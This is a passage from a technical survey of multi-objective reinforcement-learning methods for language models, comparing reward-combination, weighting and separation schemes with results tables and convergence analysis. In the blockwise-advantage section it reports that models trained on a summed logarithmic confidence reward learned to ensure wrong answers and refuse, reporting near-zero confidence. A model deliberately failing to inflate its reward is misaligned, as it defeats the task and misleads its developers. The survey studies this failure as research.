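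GDPO has had mixed results in comparisons by other researchers. He et al. trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools and tested them on BFCL-v4, a benchmark for that skill. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.82% to 32.55%) but lower with the 3-billion-parameter model (35.58% to 36.27%).

### CorrGRPO

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. GRPO therefore divides by a larger number when the rewards rise and fall together, which makes the advantages smaller. But a reward on a large scale can outweigh this adjustment. In an example with three rewards, the first two have a correlation of 0.98, yet the third's variance makes up 91% of the total.

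CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, ρ_ij, which doesn't depend on scale:

A(k) = Σ_i (r_i(k) − mean(r_i)) / (√(Σ_i Σ_j ρ_ij) + ε).

Here the rewards already include their weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A reward that is the same for the whole group is treated as uncorrelated with every reward, including itself.

CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it only rescales the advantages within each prompt's group of responses, without changing their order or ratios. It also doesn't fix the original problem. For the two prompts above, the correlations sum to 1 and 4, with square roots of 1 and 2, so the advantages are ±0.5 in both cases.

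The formula becomes unstable when two rewards are exactly opposed. Suppose half of the answers are correct but long and the other half are wrong but brief, with weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on brevity. The correlation between the rewards is −1, so the four correlations sum to zero and only ε remains in the denominator. The numerator is +0.1 for the correct answers and −0.1 for the others, so dividing by a tiny ε produces very large advantages.

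This case is unlikely in Hu and colleagues' coding task, where most of the rewards support one another. A program earns separate rewards for having valid syntax, compiling, running and passing all tests, and each step depends on the previous one. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and measured the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
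|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size. It only rescales groups, so its gain over GRPO must come from how large the updates are overall or how much each prompt contributes to them. A different learning rate might have produced part of that gain. GDPO did about as well as GRPO except at the largest size.

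### Filtering responses in GD²PO

Adding standardised advantages can still cancel them out. A response with advantages of +1 and −1 ends up with zero, just like an average response. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, remove such responses from the update. They start from GDPO's separate advantages and test two filters. The hard filter keeps a response only if none of its advantages have opposite signs, ignoring zeros. The softer filter keeps a response if

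|Σ_i w_i A_i(k)| / (Σ_i |w_i A_i(k)| + ε) > τ.

This ratio is close to 1 if the advantages agree and close to 0 if they cancel. The developer chooses the threshold τ. GD²PO also multiplies the remaining advantages by the share of the group's responses that it kept. Dropped responses already contribute nothing, so this factor reduces a prompt's influence a second time. If the remaining responses have similar advantages, a prompt with half of its responses dropped has about a quarter of the influence of a prompt with none dropped.

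The table shows how the methods treat four responses to the same prompt, with all weights set to 1. GDPO's column omits the batch-wide step, and GD²PO's uses the hard filter.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO | GD²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | +0.58 | +0.73 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Wrong but brief | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Wrong but brief | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | −1.73 | −1.58 | −0.82 | −0.39 |

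GRPO and CorrGRPO score a correct, long answer and a wrong, brief one equally. GDPO scores the correct one higher, but only because correctness is rarer in this group. GD²PO uses only the response that is both wrong and long, so the model learns to avoid it but not whether to favor correctness or brevity.

Near a Pareto front, the only choice left is how to trade one reward against the other. Once every response is good on one reward and bad on the other, the hard filter removes them all, and training stops regardless of the weights. The softer filter takes the weights into account, but it switches abruptly from keeping every response to removing every response. If the two standardised advantages are exact opposites and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, every response has a ratio of 0.6, so the filter keeps them all if its threshold is below 0.6 and removes them all if it is above.

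Liu and colleagues report that GD²PO outperformed GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on helpfulness and safety. But in Fang and colleagues' comparison for ORPG, GD²PO scored almost the same as GDPO.

### The Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF

Other methods keep a weighted sum but change the weights during training. *Safe RLHF* does this by treating harmlessness as a limit to meet. It maximises helpfulness, J_1, on the condition that average harmlessness, J_2, is at least b, where harmlessness is the negative of the cost model's score. The combined advantage is

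(A_1 + λA_2) / (1 + λ),

which gives harmlessness a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The Lagrange multiplier λ is always positive and changes as training proceeds:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(b − J_2).

When harmlessness is below the limit, λ rises. For example, if λ = 1, J_2 is two points too low and α = 0.1, one update raises λ to 1.22 and the weight on harmlessness from 0.50 to 0.55. When harmlessness is above the limit, the weight falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

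Once λ settles, training maximises an ordinary weighted sum, so the multiplier is a way to find the weights that just meet the limit. This is useful when a developer can name an acceptable level of harm more easily than decide how to weight harm against help. But λ may not settle within a training run. Lu and Jiang tested a Lagrangian method on IFEval, requiring conciseness of at least 0.85. The model followed more instructions than with any other method they tried, but its conciseness ended at 0.58.

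### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues propose two ways of adjusting rewards during training. The first is for developers who have already chosen their weights. After each step, it scores the model on validation prompts and measures ΔHV, the amount by which the new scores enlarge the hypervolume of the best ones so far. At the next step, it multiplies the weighted reward of every response by

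0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV).

This factor lies between 0.5 and 2 and is larger after a step that extended the Pareto front. It is the same for every objective, so it doesn't change the balance between them. With REINFORCE, the factor acts as a temporary change in the learning rate. With GRPO, it should have no effect, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless report different results with and without the factor under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With half the weight on accuracy, the factor raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened responses from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. If the factor does cancel, these differences are only variation between equivalent runs.

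The second method chooses the weights itself. It computes

I_i = ⟨g_i, g_1 + … + g_m⟩,

multiplies each weight by exp(ηI_i/μ), where η is the learning rate and μ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It combines the objectives at the level of rewards but still needs a gradient for each, so it gives up the saving of a single backward pass. Lu and colleagues reduce the cost by using gradients from the middle layers only.

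I_i is the first-order gain in the sum of all the objectives from a step along g_i. The method therefore gives more weight to the objective whose gradient most increases this sum, which can be the opposite of MGDA's choice. For the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), I_1 is 6 and I_2 is −1, so the method shifts weight towards the first objective, even though an equally weighted step already lowers the second. MGDA would give the first gradient a weight of only 5/17.

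Lu and colleagues' three rewards conflicted much less than this. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to shorten its answers, and most of the weight removed from conciseness moved to accuracy. The table compares the method with fixed equal weights.

| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
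| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |

Responses became shorter without a loss of accuracy, even though the weight on the conciseness reward had decreased. The benefit was limited for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose shorter responses were consistently less accurate. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models lacked the capacity to improve both conciseness and accuracy.

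SAW, a method from He and colleagues, sets the weights without gradients. It makes each weight proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a reward of 0 or 1, this is 7 if 2% of responses succeed and 0.14 if 98% do, so SAW gives less weight to rewards that the model already earns. Adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised BFCL-v4 scores by 0.08 to 1.04 points. SAW also did slightly better than gradient-based weights in all four comparisons, so the extra backward passes for gradient-based weights brought no benefit there. However, the coefficient of variation depends on where a reward's zero lies, which is clear for a count of correct answers but arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons.

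### COVER

Lu and Jiang's method COVER builds on their local covariance law, under which a small step raises an objective if its reward covaries positively with the combined score. COVER measures c_i, the covariance between reward i and the advantages that training actually uses after clipping, and averages it over the prompts in a batch. It smooths c_i over successive batches to get c̄_i and compares the result with a floor, c_i*, that the developer sets:

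log w_i ← log w_i + η_w · max(0, c_i* − c̄_i).

Here η_w sets how fast the weights change. An objective's unscaled weight rises while the covariance is below the floor and otherwise stays the same. Its share of the total can still shrink when another objective's weight rises.

Lu and Jiang tested COVER on the MATH-500 runs in which accuracy rose and then fell as a small Qwen2.5 model learned to write shorter answers. The table shows averages over three runs for several floors on accuracy's covariance.

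| Floor | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The best setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but reduced conciseness somewhat. Training on accuracy alone reached 0.535 in a separate set of runs. Accuracy's covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and floors within that range brought no clear gain. With floors of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the floor, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, acting more like a schedule than a controller that reacts to problems.

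Lu and Jiang tested on IFEval whether fixed weights could achieve the same thing, using the average values of COVER's changing weights. The fixed weights gave lower scores for following instructions (0.676 against 0.714) and conciseness (0.863 against 0.890), but a higher one for helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729). The timing of COVER's weight changes therefore seems to affect the trade-off.

COVER's results on other tasks were mixed. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it ended with a pass rate of 0.475, compared with 0.424 for equal weights, but conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. On news summaries, coverage collapsed to about 0.05 with both methods.

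A low covariance can also mean there is nothing left to learn. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model scored 0.999 for harmlessness before training, so the reward barely varied and its covariance was close to zero. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, and the score stayed at 0.999. SAW would lower the weight of such a reward, while GDPO would magnify its small remaining variation.

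### PAMA's bound

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* tries to keep MGDA's search for the shortest combined gradient while avoiding separate gradients. Its method, PAMA, starts from the gradient of PPO's clipped objective for one token. Let ρ be the token's probability ratio, and let I_i be its advantage for objective i, or zero if clipping has removed the incentive to go further. The gradient for objective i is then I_i · ∇ρ. For weights c_i that are non-negative and add up to 1,

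‖Σ_i c_i g_i‖² = ‖(Σ_i c_i I_i) · ∇ρ‖² ≤ (Σ_i c_i I_i)² · ‖∇ρ‖².

Only the first factor on the right depends on the weights. PAMA therefore minimises (Σ_i c_i I_i)², which involves a few numbers in place of vectors with billions of entries. A weighted average of the I_i can take any value between the smallest and the largest of them, so the solution is the value in that range closest to zero:

- If some advantages are positive and others negative, or if any is zero, the combined advantage is zero.
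- If all are positive, it is the smallest one.
- If all are negative, it is the one closest to zero.

For a single token, the two sides of the bound are equal because the combined advantage is one number. For a batch, one set of weights would have to cover thousands of tokens, the advantages for each objective would form a long vector, and the simple solution would no longer work. Because the derivation leaves out the averaging over samples, it makes most sense if PAMA chooses new weights for every token.

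PAMA also replaces every negative advantage with zero before combining them, which the paper calls "Noon" PPO, for "no negative". The third case then never occurs, and the combined advantage is always the smallest one. A token that is below average on any objective therefore contributes nothing, however good it is on the others. This includes tokens that are below average on every objective, so the model never learns directly from its worst responses. All four responses in the earlier table would get an advantage of zero.

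This can stop training too early. In the policy with three equally likely responses, the first reward's advantages were 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the second's were −0.4, 0.6 and −0.2. No response is above average on both rewards, so PAMA makes no update. But this policy has a common ascent direction, so it isn't Pareto stationary. If PAMA kept the negative advantages, response 3 would have a combined advantage of −0.2 and become less likely, which would improve both objectives.

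### PAMA's results and the re-implementation

The paper compares PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with a method it calls MGDA-UB, after Sener and Koltun's upper bound. This version of MGDA-UB chooses its weights with the same bound on advantages as PAMA but keeps the negative advantages, whereas Sener and Koltun used gradients of the model's internal representation. The table gives average rewards on test prompts.

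| Model and reward | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters), positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

In the GPT-2 experiment, which used eight random seeds, PAMA scored highest on both rewards. With Llama 2, it was the most harmless but had the lowest length reward. One point of that reward corresponds to 140 characters, so PAMA's responses averaged about 440 characters, compared with about 750 for the weighted sum. The paper describes this as a favourable trade-off, but neither method was better on both rewards, and the Llama 2 experiment used only one seed.

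Lu and colleagues got much worse results when they tested PAMA on mathematics with Qwen3-8B. PAMA's code was not publicly available, so they wrote their own version from the methods and settings in the PAMA paper. The table compares their version with fixed equal weights from the same set of runs.

| Training algorithm | Accuracy, PAMA | Accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.360 | 0.832 |
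| REINFORCE | 0.380 | 0.798 |
| RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE | 0.340 | 0.820 |

Under GRPO, PAMA's responses averaged 1,936 tokens, compared with 687 for the weighted sum. Lu and Jiang later recorded an accuracy of 0.31 and a length of about 1,900 tokens for the base version of Qwen3-8B before training, so PAMA seems to have left the model almost unchanged.

In Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine methods, PAMA again failed to learn mathematics with two smaller base models. On IFEval it did change the model, but towards responses of the maximum length, and it scored 0.258 for following instructions, compared with 0.693 for equal weights. These results don't independently confirm the earlier ones, because the two papers share a first author and may share an implementation.

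The failures could come from an error in the re-implementation or from the rule itself. Lu and colleagues used three rewards of 0 or 1, so under GRPO a response contributes to the update only if it succeeds on all three and each reward varies within its group. If every response to a prompt gets the same clarity reward, for example, the clarity advantage is zero for all of them and the prompt drops out of the update. PAMA's original tests used only two rewards, one of which was always length, which differs between almost any two responses.

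## Avoiding the conflict through separate tokens, parameters, models or data

Projecting gradients or combining advantages still requires deciding, at every step, how much improving one objective may worsen another. Other methods try to prevent the conflict by giving each objective its own tokens, its own directions in parameter space or its own model, or by replacing contradictory pairs in the training data.

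### Blockwise Advantage Estimation

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, even when each reward concerns a different part. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) divides the response into blocks and trains each block only on its own reward.

In the main test, a model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward for the answer block is c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for the confidence block is −(q − c)², which is highest on average when q equals the true chance of being right. An earlier method, RLCR, trains the whole response on the sum of the two rewards. The table compares the advantages for four invented responses, without dividing by the standard deviation.

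| Response | Summed reward | Every token, using the sum | Answer block | Confidence block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, q = 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.73 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Right, q = 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.49 | +0.50 | −0.12 |
| Wrong, q = 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, q = 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.50 | +0.30 |

The summed reward makes an underconfident score of 0.5 after a right answer more likely and a suitably low score of 0.2 after a wrong answer less likely. Using separate blocks reverses both changes.

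The confidence advantages in the table come from comparing each report only with reports that followed an equally right or wrong answer. The ideal comparison would use other reports on the same solution, but that requires many extra samples. Pavlenko and colleagues drew such samples for 100 problems and found that their shortcut of matching on correctness came closer to the ideal than the group average did. The shortcut becomes noisy when a group contains very few right or very few wrong answers.

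Confidence tokens can't change an answer that the model has already written, so on average the summed reward gives them the correct update too, and separate blocks mainly reduce the noise in that update. The answer tokens also affect the confidence reward, because confidence is easiest to judge when the answer is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. Blockwise training ignores this effect, which changes what the model learns and means that the update is generally not the gradient of any weighted sum of the two objectives.

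Ignoring the effect can be useful. Suppose the confidence reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p and reports q = p, its average summed reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With the logarithmic reward, the average summed reward is 0 when p = 0, falls to −0.31 at p ≈ 0.27, and becomes positive only above p ≈ 0.65. On a hard problem, a model can therefore raise its reward by making sure it is wrong. Pavlenko and colleagues observed this in models trained on the sum, which often refused to answer and reported a confidence close to zero. With the squared penalty, the average is p², which always rises with accuracy. Blockwise training also worked with the logarithmic reward, reaching 76.7% accuracy on MATH500.

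With the squared penalty, the two approaches performed about equally well. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.1% accuracy with blocks and 75.0% with RLCR. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.032 with blocks and 0.043 with RLCR. On harder competition problems, RLCR had the lower calibration error, at 0.092 compared with 0.126 for blocks. Blocks therefore made the results less sensitive to the choice of reward but did not consistently beat a well-chosen sum.

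*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) reports a larger benefit from a similar separation. Across five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, its method matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. It reduced calibration error from the untrained model's 0.435 to 0.128. The method also trains the confidence report on the share of correct answers in the group, so the separation may not explain the whole gain.

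Ma and colleagues also prove that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, using the natural gradient to measure the inner product between the two objectives' gradients. They assume that right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so raising accuracy also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But their calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed. If calibration is measured by the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, and both can change, the inner product is never negative under their other assumptions. Accuracy then rises at least as fast as average confidence, so the gap doesn't widen.

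Separate tokens don't guarantee that gradients agree, because the answer and confidence tokens still share the model's parameters.

### Objectives that have no block

Pavlenko and colleagues assume that the boundaries between blocks are known, but many rewards have no such boundaries. For example, every token affects brevity, and a refusal's opening words can determine both its helpfulness and its harmlessness.

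*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method that automatically finds the tokens relevant to some of these rewards. It needs a text describing what each reward checks, such as an instruction, an error message or a reference answer. The model computes its next-token probabilities for the same response twice, once with all these texts in the prompt and once with one reward's text removed. The more the probabilities change at a token, the more relevant that token is to the reward.

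If q_t is the relevance of token t and q̄ is the average over the response, MRTPO multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by

(1 − β) + β · q_t/q̄.

With β = 0.5, a token with four times the average relevance gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half. These multipliers average 1 across the response, so each reward's total credit stays the same.

Zhai and colleagues trained models to write database queries and found that MRTPO had higher average accuracy than GDPO, at 68.60% versus 67.32% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 73.15% versus 71.55% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Rewards can still conflict at tokens relevant to several of them. The method also suits checkable requirements better than learned scores for helpfulness or harmlessness, which lack a written explanation.

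### OrthAlign

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train on one objective after another and give each its own directions in parameter space. They start with harmlessness, which changes a layer's weight matrix W by some amount ΔW. A singular value decomposition splits this change into parts:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The v_i are perpendicular input directions, the u_i are perpendicular output directions, and the strengths σ_i are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input x, part i changes the layer's output by σ_i(v_i·x) along u_i. OrthAlign reserves the strong output directions for harmlessness and leaves the weak ones for the next objective. It replaces the next objective's gradient G with ÛÛᵀG, where the columns of Û are the weak directions.

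For example, suppose harmlessness training changed a layer's weights by a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1), which mostly affects the first output. If the helpfulness gradient has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the projection changes them to (0, 0) and (3, 4), so helpfulness training can alter only the second output. Unlike the projections in PCGrad and SafeGrad, this one doesn't require a new harmlessness gradient at every step.

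A weak direction can become important once later training strengthens it. To decide how many directions to release, OrthAlign raises the weakest strengths to the average of the strong ones and measures how much the harmlessness reward changes. It releases as many directions as it can while keeping that change within a set tolerance.

Lin and colleagues make two theoretical claims:

- **Harmlessness is protected to first order.** If its gradient lies entirely in the reserved directions, a step in the other directions has an inner product of zero with it. But the proof reserves the directions in which the harmlessness score curves most, whereas the algorithm reserves those that earlier training changed most. These need not be the same.
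- **Updates remain stable.** If no update can stretch an input by more than a factor τ, then T updates raise the layer's maximum stretch by at most Tτ. This linear growth follows from the limit on each update's size and would hold even if all the updates shared the same directions.

They also give a second-order bound, but as written it limits how much the harmlessness score can rise. A bound on how much it can fall would require the opposite curvature, which one would expect near a maximum.

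In the main experiment, training covered harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The table shows the results with UltraFeedback as the source of helpfulness and truthfulness data. RSDPO is a competing method that generates responses and selects preference pairs from them.

| Model and method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4 |
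| Llama-3, DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0 |
| Llama-3, RSDPO | 80.6% | 71.9% | 63.9 |
| Llama-3, OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6 |
| Mistral, starting model | 20.2% | 26.8% | 43.0 |
| Mistral, DPO | 27.1% | 72.9% | 66.6 |
| Mistral, RSDPO | 71.9% | 73.2% | 63.3 |
| Mistral, OrthAlign | 78.0% | 75.5% | 65.3 |

Most of OrthAlign's advantage over ordinary DPO was in harmlessness, which was trained first and so was most exposed to later training. DPO did slightly better on truthfulness, which was trained last.

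The trade-off remained in a separate test on Llama-3, where increasing the number of directions available to helpfulness from 12 to 26 lowered the share of harmless responses from 93.8% to 81.3%. Objectives trained earlier therefore take priority, and each new objective is limited to the directions they left free.

### Rewarded Soups

A developer can also train a separate model for each reward and combine the models afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average their parameters:

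θ = λ_1 θ_1 + … + λ_m θ_m,

where θ_i are the parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the λ_i are non-negative and add up to 1. This requires only one training run per reward, and the developer can change the trade-off later without further training.

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a poor network, partly because similar neurons can be in different positions. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model keep their neurons in corresponding positions, and their parameters usually stay close together. If an objective is roughly concave over this small region, its value at the averaged parameters is at least the average of its values for the separate models. Rame and colleagues call this property linear mode connectivity.

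However, averaged models can have this property and still be far from the Pareto front. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the objectives are

J_1 = −(a − 1)² − 9(b − 1)² and J_2 = −9a² − b².

The separate optima are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −2.5 on both objectives, which is better than the two models' average score of −5. But maximising an equally weighted sum of the objectives gives (0.1, 0.9), which scores −0.9 on both. Averaging does worse because it treats both parameters alike, although b affects the first objective more and a affects the second more.

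In the original experiments, averaged models did about as well as weighted sums. Rame and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-7B to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower values are better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and weighted sums scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for weighted sums.

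Averaging separately trained models did much worse when the models behaved more differently. Li and colleagues averaged their two single-reward Mistral-7B models, one of which refused most prompts, to compare the result with GAPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Pareto fronts from P-GAPO and from fixed weighted sums both completely dominated the front from averaging. The weighted sums did better even though they combined the objectives in every update instead of training a separate model on each.

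### Mixing policies instead of parameters

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine the models' token probabilities instead. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy π_i for each reward and one negative policy π_neg, which learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward. The combined policy is proportional to

π_1^(α_1) · … · π_m^(α_m) / π_neg^γ, with α_1 + … + α_m − γ = 1.

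This extends the geometric average that Shi and colleagues used for separately trained models. The formula comes from a KL-penalised objective that sums the weighted rewards and subtracts a penalty for failing on any of them. The positive and negative policies don't depend on the weights, so a user can change the weights after training.

For each token, PRISM adds the positive policies' weighted logits and subtracts γ times the negative policy's logit. In one test γ was 0.05, so making a token ten times as likely under the negative policy reduced its weight in the combination by about 11%. Combining the policies token by token only approximates the formula for whole responses, because it leaves out how well the policies agree on what could follow each token.

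The policies are also less separate than they appear in the formula, because they share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Training a positive policy updates both its prefix and the shared model, so gradients for different rewards can still conflict in the shared model. Only training the negative policy leaves the shared model unchanged. Generating text requires memory and computation for m + 1 policies, although they can run in parallel.

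Liang and colleagues' overall score on two science benchmarks averages three measures: correct format, correct answer, and both together. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.73, compared with 44.96 for GDPO, the best competing method. Much of this lead came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, PRISM used the correct format 81.25% of the time, while no other method exceeded 27.68%. Its lead in correct answers was much smaller, 33.04% to 30.80%.

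The reported lead with Qwen2.5-1.5B is 8 points, but PRISM's GPQA average doesn't match its three component scores. Recalculating it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, the lead is only 0.6 points.

PRISM also scored highest on both helpfulness and harmlessness on all three sets of test prompts. It beat the best competing scores by 0.14 and 0.16 on Alpaca, but by only 0.07 and 0.02 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a shared one, accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark fell from 36.20% to 34.38%, which suggests that the separate prefixes help.

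### Replacing conflicting preference pairs

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li and colleagues try to remove the conflict from the data. When response a scores higher on one objective and response b scores higher on another, their method, SIPO, looks for a third response, c, that is better than both on every objective. The model can then learn to prefer c to both a and b without the objectives conflicting.

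SIPO first trains one DPO model per objective on the original labels, including the conflicting ones. It then creates the new pairs in three steps:

1. The DPO models jointly generate responses under several weightings, using the decoding method of Shi and colleagues.
2. They write a critique of each response from the viewpoint of the different objectives, and then revise it.
3. SIPO keeps a revised response only if the DPO models, and averages of their parameters, all score it above both originals.

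Each DPO model then trains further on the new pairs. On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness, and a better Pareto front than all the other methods they tested.

A control experiment supports their explanation. When they applied SIPO to pairs whose labels already agreed, results didn't improve and were sometimes worse than those from joint decoding without further training. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to come simply from training on more of the model's own responses.

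The filter depends on models trained on the conflicting labels, and it isn't fully reliable. On BeaverTails, separate reward models scored the selected responses much higher for harmlessness than the originals, but 0.4 points lower for helpfulness than the responses that labellers marked as more helpful. Many of the selected responses therefore probably weren't better on both objectives.

Some conflicts have no such solution, because if a and b are both on the Pareto front of possible responses to a prompt, no response beats both on every objective. Removing conflicting pairs can also make the trade-off harder to control. When Li and colleagues varied the share of conflicting pairs, a smaller share generally narrowed the range of trade-offs that different weights could produce.

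## What the convergence guarantees assume

Many methods that work with separate gradients come with a proof of convergence. The typical theorem promises that training approaches a Pareto stationary point, from which no small step raises every objective at first order. Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, proved a recent version for MGDA with sampled gradients, building on a strategy that ChatGPT suggested. The theorem assumes the following:

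- Each objective has an upper bound, and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move.
- At step t, training draws B_t examples from a fixed dataset. The resulting gradient estimates are right on average, with an expected squared error of at most σ²/B_t.
- Each update moves the parameters by η times the shortest vector in the convex hull of the estimated gradients, and η is at most 1/(2L).

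Let d(θ) be the shortest vector computed from exact gradients, which is zero at a Pareto stationary point. With m objectives and T steps, the average of E‖d(θ_t)‖² over the run is at most

8(J_i^max − J_i(θ_0))/(ηT) + (4 + 2m)σ² · (average of 1/B_t),

where J_i^max is the upper bound of J_i and i can be any of the objectives. The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second shrinks only if the batches grow. With two objectives and a fixed batch of 64, it stays at σ²/8. Because the bound is an average over the run, it covers a checkpoint picked at random. As Chen points out, the final checkpoint has no guarantee.

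### Pareto stationary points can be poor

Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between −2 and 2, with J_1 = θ and J_2 = θ³ − 3θ.

| θ | J_1 | J_2 | g_1 | g_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Every point from −1 to 1 is Pareto stationary, because g_1 is positive there and g_2 is negative or zero. θ = 2 is better on both objectives than all of these points except θ = −1, which it beats on the first objective and matches on the second. Starting from 0, MGDA never moves, while gradient ascent on an equally weighted sum moves away from 2 and stops near −0.82. Any weight above 0.75 on J_1 leads to θ = 2.

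A point is Pareto stationary if the gradient of any one objective is zero there. The maximum of any objective therefore qualifies, however bad the others are. A minimum also qualifies, such as θ = 1, where J_2 is as low as it can be. A model that almost never solves a set of hard problems has an accuracy gradient close to zero, so it nearly satisfies the condition before it has learned to solve them.

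The vector d(θ) is never longer than the shortest gradient, so the quantity in Chen's theorem is small whenever one reward hardly varies. Lu and Jiang's model scored 0.999 for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF before training, so it was probably already close to Pareto stationary.

If every objective is concave, the Pareto stationary points are exactly the Pareto optimal ones, at least in the weak sense that no other point is better on every objective (Liu and Vicente, 2019, *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*). For objectives that are not concave, such as a language model's, the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) uses "convergence" to mean only that a method reaches Pareto stationarity.

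Li and colleagues claim in the abstract of their GAPO paper that the method converges towards a Pareto optimal solution. Their theorems describe only single updates, so they don't show where training ends up.

### Minibatch noise biases the weights

A weighted sum of unbiased gradient estimates is unbiased if the weights are fixed, but MGDA's update is biased because it computes its weights from the same noisy estimates that they multiply.

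Suppose a model has one parameter and the true gradient of both objectives is 0.5. Each gradient is estimated from a separate sample, and the estimate is +5 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average is the true gradient. With one parameter, MGDA uses the gradient with the smaller magnitude if both have the same sign, and makes no update if their signs differ.

| Estimates | Probability | MGDA's update |
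|---|---|---|
| Both +5 | 1/16 | +5 |
| Both −1 | 9/16 | −1 |
| One of each | 6/16 | 0 |

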